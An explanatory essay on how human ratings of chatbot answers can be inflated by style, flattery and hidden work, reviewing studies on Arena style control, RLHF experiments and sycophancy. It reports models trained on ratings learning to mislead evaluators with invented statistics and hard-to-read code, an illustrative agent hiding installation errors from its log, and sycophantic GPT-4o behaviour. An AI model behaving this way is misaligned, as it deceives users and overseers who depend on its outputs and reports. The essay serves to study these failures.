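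Suppose models A and B have the same R, and their answers differ only in length. A writes 600 tokens (pieces of words) and B writes 200. One simple way to measure the difference is to divide it by the total, which gives x = 400/800 = 0.5. With an invented coefficient of 0.6, the right-hand side is 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.3, and the chance that a voter prefers A is

$$\frac{1}{1 + e^{-0.3}} \approx 0.57$$

Without style control, the same 57% would place A about 52 points above B, more than the gap between first and thirtieth place in the mid-October 2026 Arena ranking. A moderate preference for long answers could therefore move a model far up the ranking.

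LMArena's *Does Sentiment Matter Too?* added the number of emojis and five levels of sentiment, from very negative to very positive, to the list of features. Scale AI's *SEAL Showdown Tech Report* describes a rival ranking that controls for length, formatting and loading time. Including loading time seems sensible given what Tan and colleagues found.

All these adjustments are limited because the votes come from ordinary answers, in which style and content vary together. If voters don't care about length but like itineraries that include opening hours and bus routes, the longer answer will usually win because those details take up space, and the coefficient for length will be positive. Style control will then lower a model's score for including the details, even though the voters were right to want them.

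In the rewriting experiment, Bharadwaj and colleagues added length with little new content, and people preferred the shorter version about two-thirds of the time. If Arena's voters have similar tastes, any advantage long answers have there must come largely from what the extra words say or seem to say. A style coefficient can even have the wrong sign, as it would for jargon. People chose answers with more jargon slightly more often in ordinary pairs, but much less often when Bharadwaj and colleagues isolated its effect. Arena acknowledges that its analysis of sentiment is observational and that a positive tone may accompany better answers.

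Style control can also remove too little. None of the features listed above measures how certain an answer sounds, so a model that states confidently that the closed museum is open would keep whatever credit its confidence brings. A style-controlled score is therefore best read as an estimate of which model voters would prefer if the answers had the same length and formatting, not as an estimate of accuracy.

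### Is fluency still the cause?

Fluency can hardly explain why people rate one current model's answer above another's, because almost all the answers are fluent. In the data that Hosking and colleagues collected in 2023, raters marked only about 1% of answers as containing grammar or spelling mistakes, and those models are now old. Fluency could still raise every score by a similar amount.

Measuring such a general lift requires badly written answers for comparison, which Wu and Aji provide. Among crowdworkers, a correct answer in good English had an expected win rate of 61% against a correct one with grammar mistakes. Fluency therefore raised ratings, though less than doubling the length did. Part of that increase is surely deserved, since ungrammatical text is harder to follow. When Wu and Aji asked the crowdworkers to judge the language alone, the expected win rate for good English was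 only about 56%. Many of them apparently did not notice or mind the mistakes.

*Style Over Substance* is best known for reporting that people rate answers with factual errors more favourably than short or ungrammatical ones. The evidence for the grammar comparison is weak. Crowdworkers barely distinguished between answers with grammar mistakes and answers with major factual errors, rating them only 10 Elo points apart, equivalent to a 51% to 49% preference. Experts clearly preferred the ungrammatical answers to the false ones.

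The wider idea of processing fluency fits current models better. In the experiment by Bharadwaj and colleagues, people chose lists and rejected jargon and padding, so they consistently picked the version that was easier to take in. This was not necessarily a mistake, because such a text is usually more useful to its reader. Carpenter and colleagues compared students' impressions with a memory test, and Hosking and colleagues compared raters' judgments with the researchers' own error counts. Of the surface qualities in these experiments on language models, only a confident tone has that kind of evidence against it.

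Coherence, the other quality that Gebreegziabher and colleagues name, has hardly been tested. None of these experiments kept the facts and sentences the same while varying how well they fitted together. Adding a numbered list changes the layout more than the logic. A direct test might give raters the same Lisbon itinerary in a sensible order and in a jumbled one, but the jumbled plan would also be less useful, because the traveller would have to cross the city several times a day. It may be impossible to vary coherence without also changing usefulness.

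Apparent completeness seems a more likely cause of inflated ratings. In *Plausibility as Failure* (Oliveira, Zagalo and colleagues, 2025), three evaluators judged answers from four chatbots, all of which wrote well, over three rounds. The evaluators tended to treat dense text and many references as signs of quality, often without checking whether the references were relevant or even existed. One prompt asked for help with a mid-May trip to Japan for someone who hoped to see the cherry blossom. Le Chat suggested three cherry blossom festivals that would be over by then, and mentioned only at the end that most of the blossom would be gone. The evaluators rarely objected to such misplaced suggestions and often seemed to regard extra material as a bonus.

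The three evaluators belonged to the research team, and they often disagreed. When they rated the relevance of one answer about a train journey, one gave it the lowest score, another a middling score and the third the highest. The answers also differed in content, not just density, so the evaluators may sometimes have rewarded information that really was useful. A stricter experiment would have people rate the same answer with and without references unrelated to its claims.

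## Do raters accept wrong answers, and does training on ratings make this worse?

Raters who seldom check a reference presumably miss errors too, but researchers can measure how many only when the correct answer is known. They have used programming questions and reading tests, which have known answers, to measure how often raters accept wrong ones.

### Errors that programmers missed

Kabir, Udo-Imeh and colleagues (2023), in *Is Stack Overflow Obsolete?*, put 517 questions from Stack Overflow, a question-and-answer site for programmers, to the free version of ChatGPT, then running GPT-3.5. The researchers judged that 52% of the answers contained incorrect information. Twelve programmers then rated a total of 56 pairs, each consisting of a ChatGPT answer and the accepted human answer from the site. They did not recognise 39% of the incorrect answers as incorrect.

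All of these programmers ran code from at least one answer, and seven looked up terms they didn't know. Someone who only read the answers would probably have missed more errors. The programmers tended to miss errors when checking them meant setting up a program or working through long documentation.

Afterwards, seven of the twelve said that ChatGPT's logical explanations and thorough, easy-to-read solutions had made them believe a wrong answer. Six blamed their own lack of expertise, although the researchers found no significant link between expertise and missed errors. These accounts are weak evidence about the cause, because the researchers didn't show participants the same mistakes in worse prose.

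Although the programmers accepted many wrong answers, they still tended to favor the better source. They gave the human answers an average of 4.41 for correctness and ChatGPT's 3.21, and they preferred the human answer 65% of the time. But they could tell which answer came from ChatGPT about 81% of the time, so some of them may have preferred the human answers because they distrusted ChatGPT. Of the ChatGPT answers they preferred, 77% were wrong, but that figure is hard to interpret without knowing how many of the ChatGPT answers they saw were wrong.

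For *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs*, Gudibande, Wallace and colleagues (2023) trained smaller models to imitate ChatGPT's answers. Crowdworkers judged about 70% of the imitations to be as good as ChatGPT's own answers or better. But on tests of factual knowledge, programming and exam questions, the imitation models had improved little or not at all, except on tasks that the training examples covered well. They had learned ChatGPT's style without most of its knowledge. The study does not show how often raters accept wrong answers, because the crowdworkers rated answers to general requests while the tests used other questions. A polished answer to an easy request may have deserved its rating, in which case the mistake would be to treat that rating as evidence of general ability.

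Explanations can also raise people's confidence in an answer. In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2025) asked people to estimate how likely a model's answers to multiple-choice and trivia questions were to be correct. People overestimated the model's accuracy when they saw its usual explanations. Longer explanations made them more confident even when the answers were no more accurate, and did not help them tell right answers from wrong ones. Their estimates were closer to the model's actual accuracy when the explanations expressed as much uncertainty as the model's internal probabilities implied.

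This is compatible with the rewriting experiment by Bharadwaj and colleagues, in which people mostly rejected padded answers. Those participants chose the answer they liked better, whereas Steyvers and colleagues asked how likely an answer was to be right. A reader can find an explanation tedious and still take its length as a sign that the model knows the subject. People also respond to what an explanation contains. *Tailored to you* (Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment in which few people adopted an AI system's moral advice when it came with bad reasons.

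### An experiment with training

These studies don't show what happens when a developer trains a model on such judgments. Wen and colleagues tested this and found that approval rose after RLHF while correctness barely changed, but how much we can conclude from their experiment depends on its details.

The reading task came from QuALITY, a set of questions about passages that average about 5,000 tokens. For each question, the researchers kept the correct answer and the most tempting wrong one, and the model had to choose one and argue for it. Groups of three to five people with no time limit had established the correct answers. The programming task came from APPS, a collection of algorithmic problems. A program counted as correct only if it passed every test for its problem, about 34 on average.

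Both models were small even for their time, with seven billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model). Wen and colleagues trained them with three different rewards:

- For one version of the reading task, a reward model learned to predict people's verdicts on arguments about such questions.
- For another version, a reward model learned from 38,716 pairwise Arena votes.
- For programming, a program earned the reward if it passed the two easiest tests for its problem. In a pilot study, evaluators had written only 2.4 simple tests per program, and this reward agreed with their verdicts almost as well as they agreed with each other.

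The evaluators were screened and paid more for correct verdicts. For the reading questions, the researchers hired 45 native English speakers with experience in reading and question-answering, many of them teachers, writers or editors, and kept 35 after a trial that removed people who simply agreed with the model. For programming, they kept 10 of 20 students. Evaluators had 3 minutes for a reading question, with the passage in front of them, and 10 minutes for a program, which they could run on their own test cases. A correct verdict on a reading question paid \$3 and a wrong one \$1.50. In programming, a correct verdict given with full confidence paid \$9, and a wrong one \$1. Nobody judged the same question twice or knew which version of the model had written the answer.

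| Task and reward | Wrong answers approved, before → after | All verdicts that were wrong, before → after |
|---|---|---|
| Reading, verdicts on arguments | 41.0% → 65.1% | 42.9% → 58.5% |
| Reading, Arena votes | 46.7% → 70.2% | 40.8% → 48.2% |
| Programming, two easy tests | 29.6% → 47.9% | 31.3% → 45.7% |

The false acceptance rate rose by 24.1 points in the first row and by 18.3 points in programming. These rates cover only questions that the model got wrong both before and after training, so a change in question difficulty can't explain the rise. After training, the evaluators in the first row were wrong more often than if they had tossed a coin.

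After training, the arguments for wrong answers contained more convincing evidence, some of it invented. One cited made-up statistics about the economic benefits of open-access publishing, and the evaluator wrote that the figures showed the answer was correct. The arguments also became more consistent. Before training, the model sometimes argued for one option and then chose the other, which made the error easier to spot. This is some of the best evidence that coherence can hide mistakes. However, it comes from examples and evaluators' comments, and the researchers did not vary coherence by itself.

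The programs changed in nearly the opposite way. They became harder to read, with more tangled logic and fewer separate, named parts. In one example, a program from before training passed 58.1% of the official tests, and its clear structure let the evaluator see that it ignored one condition. The later program passed only 32.6%, but the evaluator couldn't follow it, wrote three tests, and accepted it when it passed them all. A few easy tests were apparently not enough to protect evaluators, because the model had been trained to pass tests like these. Fluency can't explain why the evaluator accepted the later program, and the rating wasn't strictly immediate, since the evaluator had run the program first.

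### The time limit and the missing stories

Reading 5,000 tokens takes roughly a quarter of an hour at an ordinary speed, and the evaluators had three minutes. The limit must account for much of the high error rate on the reading task, since people with unlimited time had found the correct answers. It can't explain the rise by itself, because it was the same before and after training. The evaluators also tried at least as hard after training as before. They used the full three minutes on the reading task both before and after training, and in programming they spent slightly longer on the later programs (558 seconds against 540) and wrote slightly more tests. The error rate went up for 71% to 90% of evaluators, depending on the task and reward, so the rise was not due to a few gullible people.

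The time limit probably made the effect of training larger. Raters can notice a contradiction within an argument in seconds, but they have to search the passage to catch an invented quotation. If training replaces errors that are quick to spot with errors that take longer to find, it will mislead raters most when they are short of time. Wen and colleagues did not test a longer limit, so we don't know how much of the rise would have remained if raters had half an hour per question.

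On 160 of the questions, models trained only on true correctness were more accurate than the original models, and the false acceptance rate rose much less than it did with training on the imitated judgments. So the effect depended on the kind of reward and not only on the extra training.

The experiment has a more serious weakness. Chandna, Fluri and Carroll, in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, inspected the code and found that during training the model received only about the first tenth of a typical story. They had GPT-4o compare the full and shortened stories, and it judged that 86% to 88% of the questions had become unanswerable. The reward models never saw the story. So most of the time the language model could only guess, and the reward model could only score how plausible the argument sounded. When Chandna and colleagues reran the training,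 the model learned to give the same letter, always A or always B, about 98% of the time.

They then repaired the version that used Arena votes by switching to a newer model, Llama 3.1, having it reason step by step, and giving the full story to both the language model and the reward model.

| Reading task, Arena votes | Accuracy before RLHF | Accuracy after RLHF |
|---|---|---|
| Original experiment | about 52% | about 50% |
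| Repaired experiment | 49% | 72% |

With two options, guessing gives 50%, so training left the model at chance in the original experiment. With the full stories, the same kind of reward made a newer model, Llama 3.1, much more accurate. Chandna and colleagues also trained Llama 3.1 on the shortened stories to separate the effect of the stories from that of the model. It stayed close to chance, so the stories account for most of the gain. But its accuracy did not fall as its reward rose, so part of the original result may depend on the older model.

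Wen and colleagues defend both choices in a reply included in *Do language models really learn to mislead humans via RLHF*, another version of the critique. They point out that training software commonly shortens long inputs, and that a reward model without the story resembles a rater with no time to read it. The comparison is fair, but it doesn't justify withholding the story from the language model that has to answer the question, and a company that trained a product this way would regard it as a bug.

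Evaluators did accept more wrong answers after training, and the critique does not change that. It does undermine the inference that ordinary training has the same effect, because in ordinary training a model can usually improve by being right. Chandna and colleagues accept that optimising for human feedback creates an incentive to mislead, but they doubt that this experiment shows how strong the incentive is in practice. They repaired only one of the three versions and did not repeat the human evaluation, so nobody has shown that the false acceptance rate would stay flat in the repaired version. The critique applies less to the programming result, because only about a third of the problem descriptions were cut off. Even there, a tight limit on program length may have encouraged the dense code that confused evaluators.

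Nobody seems to have repeated the human part of the experiment with a current model. The figures of 24.1 and 18.3 points come from two older, weak models and an unusual training setup, so they show that the effect is possible, but not how large it is in today's chatbots.

### Why training can widen the gap

If raters reward both being right and seeming right, RLHF will produce more of whichever is easier to increase.

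The approval formula, p = F + (1 − F − M)a, gives an idea of the incentives. Approval can rise because the model becomes more accurate or because its errors become more convincing:

$$\frac{\partial p}{\partial a} = 1-F-M \qquad\qquad \frac{\partial p}{\partial F} = 1-a$$

The left expression is the gain in approval for each extra point of accuracy, and the right expression is the gain for each extra point of false acceptance. The table assumes that raters reject a tenth of correct answers (M = 0.10).

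| Accuracy (illustration) | False acceptance rate | Gain from 1 point more accuracy | Gain from 1 point more false acceptance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50% | 0.40 points | 0.50 points |
| 50% | 70% | 0.20 points | 0.50 points |
| 95% | 50% | 0.40 points | 0.05 points |

For a model that is right half the time, making its errors more convincing raises its ratings slightly more than making fewer errors. Once raters accept 70% of wrong answers, improving accuracy raises ratings only half as much as before, because correct answers then have little advantage over wrong ones. The process can therefore reinforce itself. For a model that is right 95% of the time, few errors are left to disguise, and improving accuracy raises ratings eight times as much as disguising errors does.

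The effect of training on ratings depends as much on how easily accuracy and persuasiveness can improve as on how much each raises the rating. In the original reading experiment, the model had not seen the story, so it couldn't become more accurate, but it learned to write better arguments. Giving the model the story made accuracy easy to improve. By this reasoning, training on ratings should do the most harm on tasks that are too hard for the model and also hard for the rater to check. The Lisbon itinerary could be such a task if the chatbot can't look up opening hours, because it could learn that travellers give higher ratings to plans that list exact hours without learning which museums have closed.

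The reward model adds another source of error, because training raises its scores directly and people's ratings only indirectly. If a language model learns a trick that raises the reward model's scores but looks silly to people, this is fairly harmless, since the developers will notice it when they read the answers. But a trick that also works on people can persist, because, as Wen and colleagues point out, the same answers may fool developers who spot-check a few outputs.

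### Raters who see only the log

Even a sensible rater can reward the wrong behaviour if part of the model's work is hidden. For instance, when ChatGPT searches the web, users rate its answer without seeing the pages it found. Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024) analyse this situation mathematically in *When Your AIs Deceive You*.

In their model, the rater sees an incomplete record of what happened, forms a belief about the rest, and compares outputs by their expected value under that belief. The rater's choices are noisy, like votes in the Bradley-Terry model. The training procedure is based on the false assumption that the rater saw everything, so with unlimited data it will favour the behaviour that *appears* most valuable to the rater.

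In one of their examples, an AI agent (a model that carries out tasks on a computer) has to install a graphics card driver and then a software package called CUDA. The rater sees only a log file. Installing the driver is worth 1 point, and installing CUDA adds 10. A failed CUDA installation subtracts 5, for a total of −4. The agent can also add a command that keeps error messages out of the log. If the installation then fails, the total drops to −5 because hiding the failure leaves the user worse off.

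Suppose CUDA installs successfully half the time. If the log mentions only the driver, the rater can't tell whether the agent stopped there (worth 1) or hid a failure (worth −5). A rater who considers both equally likely will value this log at

$$0.5 \times 1 + 0.5 \times (-5) = -2$$

A visible failure is worth −4. Hiding it makes the result look 2 points better but actually makes it 1 point worse. The averages follow from these numbers.

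| What the agent does | True average value | Average value to the rater |
|---|---|---|
| Tries CUDA and logs any errors | 0.5 × 11 + 0.5 × (−4) = 3.5 | 3.5 |
| Tries CUDA and hides any errors | 0.5 × 11 + 0.5 × (−5) = 3.0 | 0.5 × 11 + 0.5 × (−2) = 4.5 |
| Stops after the driver | 1.0 | −2.0 |

Training on the ratings will select the agent that hides its errors. The rater overestimates this agent by 1.5 points and ranks it above the honest agent, even though the rater already suspects a cover-up half the time. In this example, the rater ranks the agent that logs honestly higher only if the rater assumes a hidden failure more than five-sixths of the time.

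Making raters more suspicious doesn't always solve the problem. Suppose CUDA installs successfully only 10% of the time and the rater assumes a hidden failure with 90% probability. The agent's best choice is to stop after installing the driver, which is worth 1 point, but the rater values that log at −4.4 because the agent seems to be hiding a failure. Attempting CUDA openly is worth −2.5 on average, and the rater values it accurately. Training therefore favors the attempt, and the agent wastes effort to show that it has nothing to hide.

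Lang and colleagues call the first failure deceptive inflation, where the behaviour makes the rater overestimate the result more. They call the second overjustification, where the behaviour sacrifices real value to keep the rater from underestimating the result. They prove that if training on ratings selects a behaviour that is not truly the best, that behaviour must involve at least one of these failures when compared with a truly best behaviour that the ratings fail to select. The proof assumes that the same course of hidden events always produces the same record. Training that accounted for what the rater could and couldn't see helped in three of four simulated cases. It did not help with the hidden errors in the table, because the ratings did not contain enough information to identify the right behaviour.

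This theorem is about an idealised rater and doesn't estimate how often real training goes wrong. It matters for the claim by Gebreegziabher and colleagues because fluency plays no part in it. The log is equally well written in every case and the rater reads it correctly, but the rating is still too high because of what the log leaves out. A chatbot that fails to open the Lisbon museum's website and recommends the museum without mentioning the failure would be overrated for the same reason.

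### When ratings reward agreement

Users can also reward an answer for agreeing with them. *Do Large Language Models Get Caught in Hofstadter-Mobius Loops?* (2026) summarises an analysis by Sharma and colleagues of human preference data collected by Anthropic. It found that answers matching the user's beliefs were more likely to be preferred, and that training against models of those preferences sometimes sacrificed truthfulness for agreement.

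The GPT-4o update that OpenAI withdrew in April 2025 is the best-known case in a real product. OpenAI's explanation is close to the account of incentives above. The company wrote that users' thumbs ratings can favour agreeable answers, and that the update's changes had together weakened the main reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check, though each change had looked beneficial by itself. On this account, the thumbs data did harm partly because the main signal no longer counterbalanced it.

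OpenAI's checks before the launch did not make up for this. They included no specific test for sycophancy, and the A/B test relied on users' reactions, the same kind of evidence used in training. If users like flattery, training on their ratings will make the model flatter them more, and it will then score higher on a test based on their ratings.

Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025) tested how flattering answers affect users in *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence*. About 1,600 people took part in two experiments on conflicts with other people, and in one of them they discussed a real conflict from their own lives with a chatbot. People who received answers that took their side became more convinced that they were right and less willing to repair the relationship than people who received less flattering answers. They also rated the answers higher in quality,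 trusted the model more and were more willing to use it again, so a developer who looked only at the ratings would have chosen the flattering model.

Whether the ratings were too high depends on whether those people should have apologised. Someone who had been wronged might be better off with the supportive answer. The researchers measured intentions just after the conversation, not whether anyone made up with a friend or partner. Still, a chatbot that is given only one side of a quarrel has little basis for telling nearly everyone that they are right. Akbulut and colleagues also cite a benchmark by Cheng and colleagues in which advice from several language models was more sycophantic than advice from people.

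We can't learn much about fluency from either case, because GPT-4o wrote fluent English before and after the update, and so did the chatbots in both arms of the experiment. Like a surface quality, agreement can be noticed without checking anything, but it is a matter of the answer's verdict rather than how well the answer is written. Its effect also seems to depend on the topic. When Bharadwaj and colleagues made answers to general questions more agreeable, people chose them only about half the time. Flattery may matter more when the question is about the person asking it, and correcting a rating for length, formatting or grammar would not remove that advantage.

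## Do people lower their ratings after they have used an answer?

Someone who uses a chatbot to draft a message to an estranged friend may think less of the draft after the friend replies. Gebreegziabher and colleagues built a tool to collect second ratings after events like this. They base their suggestion that immediate ratings overestimate performance on the data it recorded.

### A second rating two days later

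The tool, BITE, is a Chrome browser extension that works with ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini. A language model checks whether a conversation belongs to one of nine topics, such as travel, shopping or homework. If it does, the extension opens a small window where the user can rate the response from 1 to 5 for helpfulness, accuracy, relevance, trust, clarity and harmfulness. Users can ignore the window.

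BITE then compares the conversation with the emails that the user opens in Gmail. An email counts as a match if it is on the same topic and its Jaccard similarity to the conversation is above 0.5:

$$J = \frac{\text{number of different words in both texts}}{\text{number of different words in either text}}$$

If each text contains 150 different words, they have to share more than 100 of them. The rule is demanding and depends heavily on length. For example, a chat about Lisbon might contain 400 different words and a hotel's confirmation email 150. Even if every word of the email appeared in the chat, the similarity would be only 150/400, or about 0.38, so BITE would not prompt the user for a second rating. It would more easily detect an email into which the user had pasted the chatbot's text.

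Gebreegziabher and colleagues point out that a match doesn't prove that anyone acted on the answer. A student who opens a classmate's email about an assignment may not have used the chatbot's help. People also act on answers without receiving an email, for instance when they cook from a recipe.

When BITE finds a match, it shows the user the exchange again, with a summary of related browsing since then. The user then reports whether the exchange influenced a decision and whether they would now rate the exchange differently. Their second answer is a delayed rating, meaning a later score for the same output, whether or not they know how things turned out. The question itself may encourage people to change their ratings.

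Eight people used BITE for two weeks in their everyday work. Five were students, and the others were a teaching assistant, an estate agent and an IT consultant. Of the 182 conversations, 71 received both ratings, and the second came 44.0 hours after the first on average. Homework made up 69% of the captured events. Shopping and travel, where a purchase or a trip can show whether the advice was good, made up about 15%. So typically a student re-rated help with an assignment about two days later, probably before a teacher had marked it.

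### What the participants changed

| Quality | Ratings lowered | Ratings raised | Average change | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Relevance | 36 | 18 | −0.32 | above 0.1 |
| Trust | 32 | 8 | −0.38 | 0.045 |
| Clarity | 29 | 0 | −0.75 | 0.068 |
| Accuracy | 20 | 3 | −0.28 | above 0.1 |
| Harmfulness | 0 | 15 | +0.21 | 0.083 |

The p-value is the probability that chance alone would produce a shift at least this lopsided. Only the fall in trust is statistically significant at the usual threshold of 0.05.

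Ratings became less favourable on all five qualities, including harmfulness, where a higher score is worse, but many individual ratings did not change. Assuming participants answered every question both times, they left the accuracy score unchanged in 48 of the 71 conversations and the trust score unchanged in 31.

Participants also raised 29 ratings of relevance, trust or accuracy. One participant discussed a school project with a chatbot, read several research papers, and then raised his ratings for relevance and accuracy from "very" to "extremely". He explained that he had had more time to reflect on how accurate the answer was.

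Gebreegziabher and colleagues say that participants often revised their ratings of accuracy and relevance, then suggest that immediate feedback may overestimate performance. Neither change was statistically significant, and only harmfulness was revised less often than accuracy. Helpfulness is missing from the results table, although it was the first question on the form and comes closest to downstream utility.

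### Eight people and five tests

The p-values come from the Wilcoxon signed-rank test, which leaves out ratings that stayed the same, ranks the remaining changes by size, and compares the total rank of the falls with that of the rises.

The researchers can't have treated each conversation as a separate piece of evidence. All 29 changes in clarity went down, and for 29 independent changes the test would give a p-value far below 0.001. The published value of 0.068 fits a much smaller number. When *n* changes of different sizes all go in one direction, the usual approximation gives

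$$z = \frac{n(n+1)/4}{\sqrt{n(n+1)(2n+1)/24}}$$

For n = 4 this is 5/√7.5 = 1.83, which gives a p-value of 0.068. Three changes of equal size in one direction give a p-value of 0.083, the published value for harmfulness. This reconstruction is not in the paper, but it suggests that Gebreegziabher and colleagues reduced each participant's ratings to one figure, such as an average change, and tested those figures. If so, the 29 lower ratings for clarity came from a few people.

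Counting people is sounder than counting conversations, because a single student who became disillusioned with chatbots during the fortnight could have lowered a dozen ratings. If the 40 changes in trust were independent, chance would produce a split as uneven as 32 to 8 less than once in 5,000 tries, but changes by the same student may not be independent.

The sounder method leaves very little data. If four people change their ratings at random, all four will move in the same direction one time in eight, so the exact p-value for clarity would be 0.125. For three people it would be 0.25. The published figures use an approximation that is unreliable for groups this small, and the result for trust is based on eight people at most.

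The researchers also tested five qualities and mention no correction for multiple tests. If none of the ratings had really shifted and the five tests were independent, there would be about a 23% chance of at least one p-value below 0.05 (1 − 0.95⁵). The qualities are related, so the true chance is probably lower. The Bonferroni correction, a standard method, would require a p-value below 0.01, and the p-value for trust is well above that.

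Careless re-rating could also produce one-sided changes like those in the table if most first ratings were near the ends of the scale. A participant who first gave 5 for clarity could only repeat or lower that score, and one who first gave 1 for harmfulness could only repeat or raise it. The table doesn't give the average first scores, so we can't use it to check whether they were near these limits. Carelessness is a less convincing explanation for the size of the changes in clarity. If the average change of −0.75 covers all 71 conversations, the 29 lower ratings fell by about 1.8 points each, which is a lot for a careless mistake.

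The participants' opinions may still have fallen. Their ratings of all five qualities moved the same way, and in interviews several people gave good reasons for thinking less of an answer. But the study had no comparison group, so it can't show that using the answers caused any drop. It also doesn't show what the participants would have said about the other 111 conversations.

### What changed their minds

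The clearest case is the estate agent's. ChatGPT described a workplace policy to her, and she emailed the description to colleagues with complete confidence because she "was sure of the source". A colleague replied that the policy had been repealed. She confirmed this elsewhere and lowered her rating.

Fluency may not have affected her first rating. Nothing in the description showed that it was out of date, as with the sentence about the closed museum in Lisbon. She trusted ChatGPT as a source, and she might have trusted a badly written answer from it too.

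Another participant cooked a recipe that had looked useful. Parts of it were confusing, so she needed help from YouTube, and the meal was smaller than she expected. BITE had not captured this conversation, so it is an anecdote and not one of the 71 pairs. It may still explain why clarity ratings fell, since instructions can seem clear to a reader who hasn't yet tried to follow them.

Ratings for clarity, which the form defined as how easy the response was to understand and follow, had the largest average fall. This does not fit well with the claim that fluency and coherence inflate immediate ratings. If good writing had only distracted people from weak content, one would expect ratings for accuracy and trust to fall while clarity held up, because the text was as easy to read as before. Clarity is the closest quality to fluency and coherence that Gebreegziabher and colleagues measured, but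 they did not ask about either directly or vary how well the answers were written.

Fluent writing may have given participants a false sense of having understood, as a smooth lecturer gave students false confidence in their memory. If so, that would support the claim. To test this, researchers would have to give people the same instructions in better and worse prose and watch them try to follow each version.

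The study recorded no outcomes, so when a student lowered the accuracy score of a homework answer, nobody checked whether the answer was wrong. Gebreegziabher and colleagues call their findings exploratory and note that two weeks is too short to assess decisions about careers or money, that most participants were frequent chatbot users, and that some conversations took place on phones, where BITE couldn't record them.

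They add that people who know researchers are watching may judge more critically than usual. The payment could have strengthened this tendency. Participants received \$40, or up to \$100 in total if they checked in regularly and wrote substantial comments, so they had a reason to find something to say about an old conversation.

The participants don't seem to have stopped trusting chatbots. In daily check-ins over the two weeks, they continued to report that they agreed with the answers and acted on them. Their trust fell by a third of a point, but they may have used the chatbot just as much.

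### Ratings later in a conversation

Opinions of a model can also depend on how far into a conversation people rate it. *Evaluating LLM-Generated Versus Human-Authored Responses in Role-Play Dialogues* (Lu, Jeuring and Gatt, 2025) used a training exercise in which a client negotiates the price of a software contract with a supplier. The supplier speaks 23 times after an opening greeting. For each of these turns, the researchers had a human-written reply from the exercise and a reply from a small Llama 3 model that they had trained further on 90 similar exercises. Each of the 38 participants went through about half of the exercise, chose the better reply at every turn, and afterwards rated both versions.

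Lu and colleagues report that the model's replies got worse as the dialogue went on, while the human replies improved. Their statistics support the human improvement better than the model's decline. On a scale from 1 to 5, the overall rating of the human replies rose by 0.027 points per turn. The model's slope was 0.029 points lower, so its rating fell by 0.002 points per turn.

| Overall rating | Change per turn | Change from turn 1 to turn 23 |
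|---|---|---|
| Human replies | +0.027 | about +0.6 |
| Model's replies | −0.002 | about −0.04 |

So the gap opened because the human replies improved and the model's did not. The model's replies became slightly less natural, by about a tenth of a point on a three-point scale.

The choices between replies show no such trend, as the share of participants who preferred the model's reply did not change significantly as the dialogue went on. It was below half in 20 of the 23 turns and varied mostly with the content of particular replies. At turn 12, only 5% chose the model's reply, which flatly refused a discount, while the human reply offered a free consultant for two weeks. The script may also have favoured the human reply, because the client then gives thanks for the suggestion, which makes sense only after the offer.

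Participants rated a new reply at every turn and used none of them, so this isn't evidence that people lower their opinion of an answer after using it. It does suggest that a visitor to an arena who votes after the first reply may miss a difference that would become obvious by the twentieth. But one exercise with one small model can't show how common such differences are, especially with current models, which handle long conversations much better.

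### Thumbs ratings and regret

Anthropic has far more ratings than either of these studies. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) searched for conversations in which Anthropic's chatbot Claude might distort a user's beliefs, value judgments or actions. For example, Claude might confirm a user's suspicion that the neighbours are spying on them, call a partner "toxic", or write every message that a user sends to a romantic interest. The researchers call this disempowerment potential, which means that a conversation could lead someone astray, not that it did.

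Severe cases were rare in a sample of 1.5 million conversations from one week in December 2025. The most common kind, in which Claude confirmed a delusion or supplied invented information, occurred in about 1 in 1,300 conversations. Sharma and colleagues studied how users felt about such exchanges using a separate set of 563,612 conversations that users had rated with a thumbs-up or thumbs-down between October 2024 and November 2025. Of these ratings, 79.8% were positive. A version of Claude classified the conversations, and in a check against human labels, more than 95% of its classifications were within one step on a four-step scale.

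The table compares the share of positive ratings with that baseline. The middle column covers conversations with moderate or severe potential for distortion, and the right-hand column covers those in which the user's words suggested the distortion had occurred.

| What Claude might distort | Potential only | Signs that it happened |
|---|---|---|
| Beliefs | Above baseline | Above baseline |
| Value judgments | Above baseline | Substantially below |
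| Actions | Above baseline | Substantially below |

The two columns contain different conversations, mostly from different people, and nobody in this analysis rated the same conversation twice. The comparison therefore does not directly show a gap between how users perceive such exchanges "in the moment" and how they experience them afterwards, although that is a natural reading and the one in Anthropic's summary of the research. Each thumbs-up or thumbs-down also applies to the whole conversation up to that point, so a user who disliked one piece of advice may have been rating something else.

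The fall in ratings for actions comes partly from the method. Claude's classifier usually identified a distorted action by the user's regret, in remarks such as "it wasn't me" or "I should have listened to my own intuition". People who write such things will tend to press thumbs-down, as Sharma and colleagues note. Suppose that 100 people send a message that Claude has drafted. Ninety are satisfied and never mention it again, and ten return to complain. Only the ten would show signs of a distorted action, and their low ratings wouldn't be evidence about the other ninety. We therefore can't use the table to estimate how often people regret advice that they first liked.

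It does show that some users come back after acting on an answer and give it a thumbs-down if the result was bad. Thumbs data therefore include some ratings made after the user knew the outcome, mixed in with immediate ones. A company could separate the two if it knew which users had already acted when they rated.

The high ratings in the middle column also need caution, because they may partly reflect when the conversations took place. Between December 2024 and July 2025, the share of positive ratings across all conversations rose from 72.8% to 83.7%, and it stayed above 81% for the rest of the period. Conversations with potential for distortion also became more common, especially after May 2025, so a flagged conversation was more likely to come from a month when ratings were higher overall. Even if users liked these conversations no more than others, this timing could easily put their ratings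 two or three points above the overall baseline. Sharma and colleagues checked that the pattern held across topics, but they don't mention a comparison within months. If anything, the timing makes the low ratings for regretted actions more striking.

A high rating for such a conversation is also not clearly a mistake. In a related test, Sharma and colleagues wrote prompts that invited Claude to take over a decision. In one prompt, a user who had a report due at five o'clock and still hadn't eaten at one o'clock asked Claude to "just decide for me". One answer told the user to eat, rest for ten minutes and then work for 45. The other gave much the same advice but handed the decision back at the end. Under the researchers' grading, the first answer was disempowering, but Anthropic's reward model scored it higher. Many people would also prefer it. Across all 360 prompts, choosing answers by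 the reward model's score did not much change how common disempowering answers were, so the preference in the thumbs data did not simply carry over into this model.

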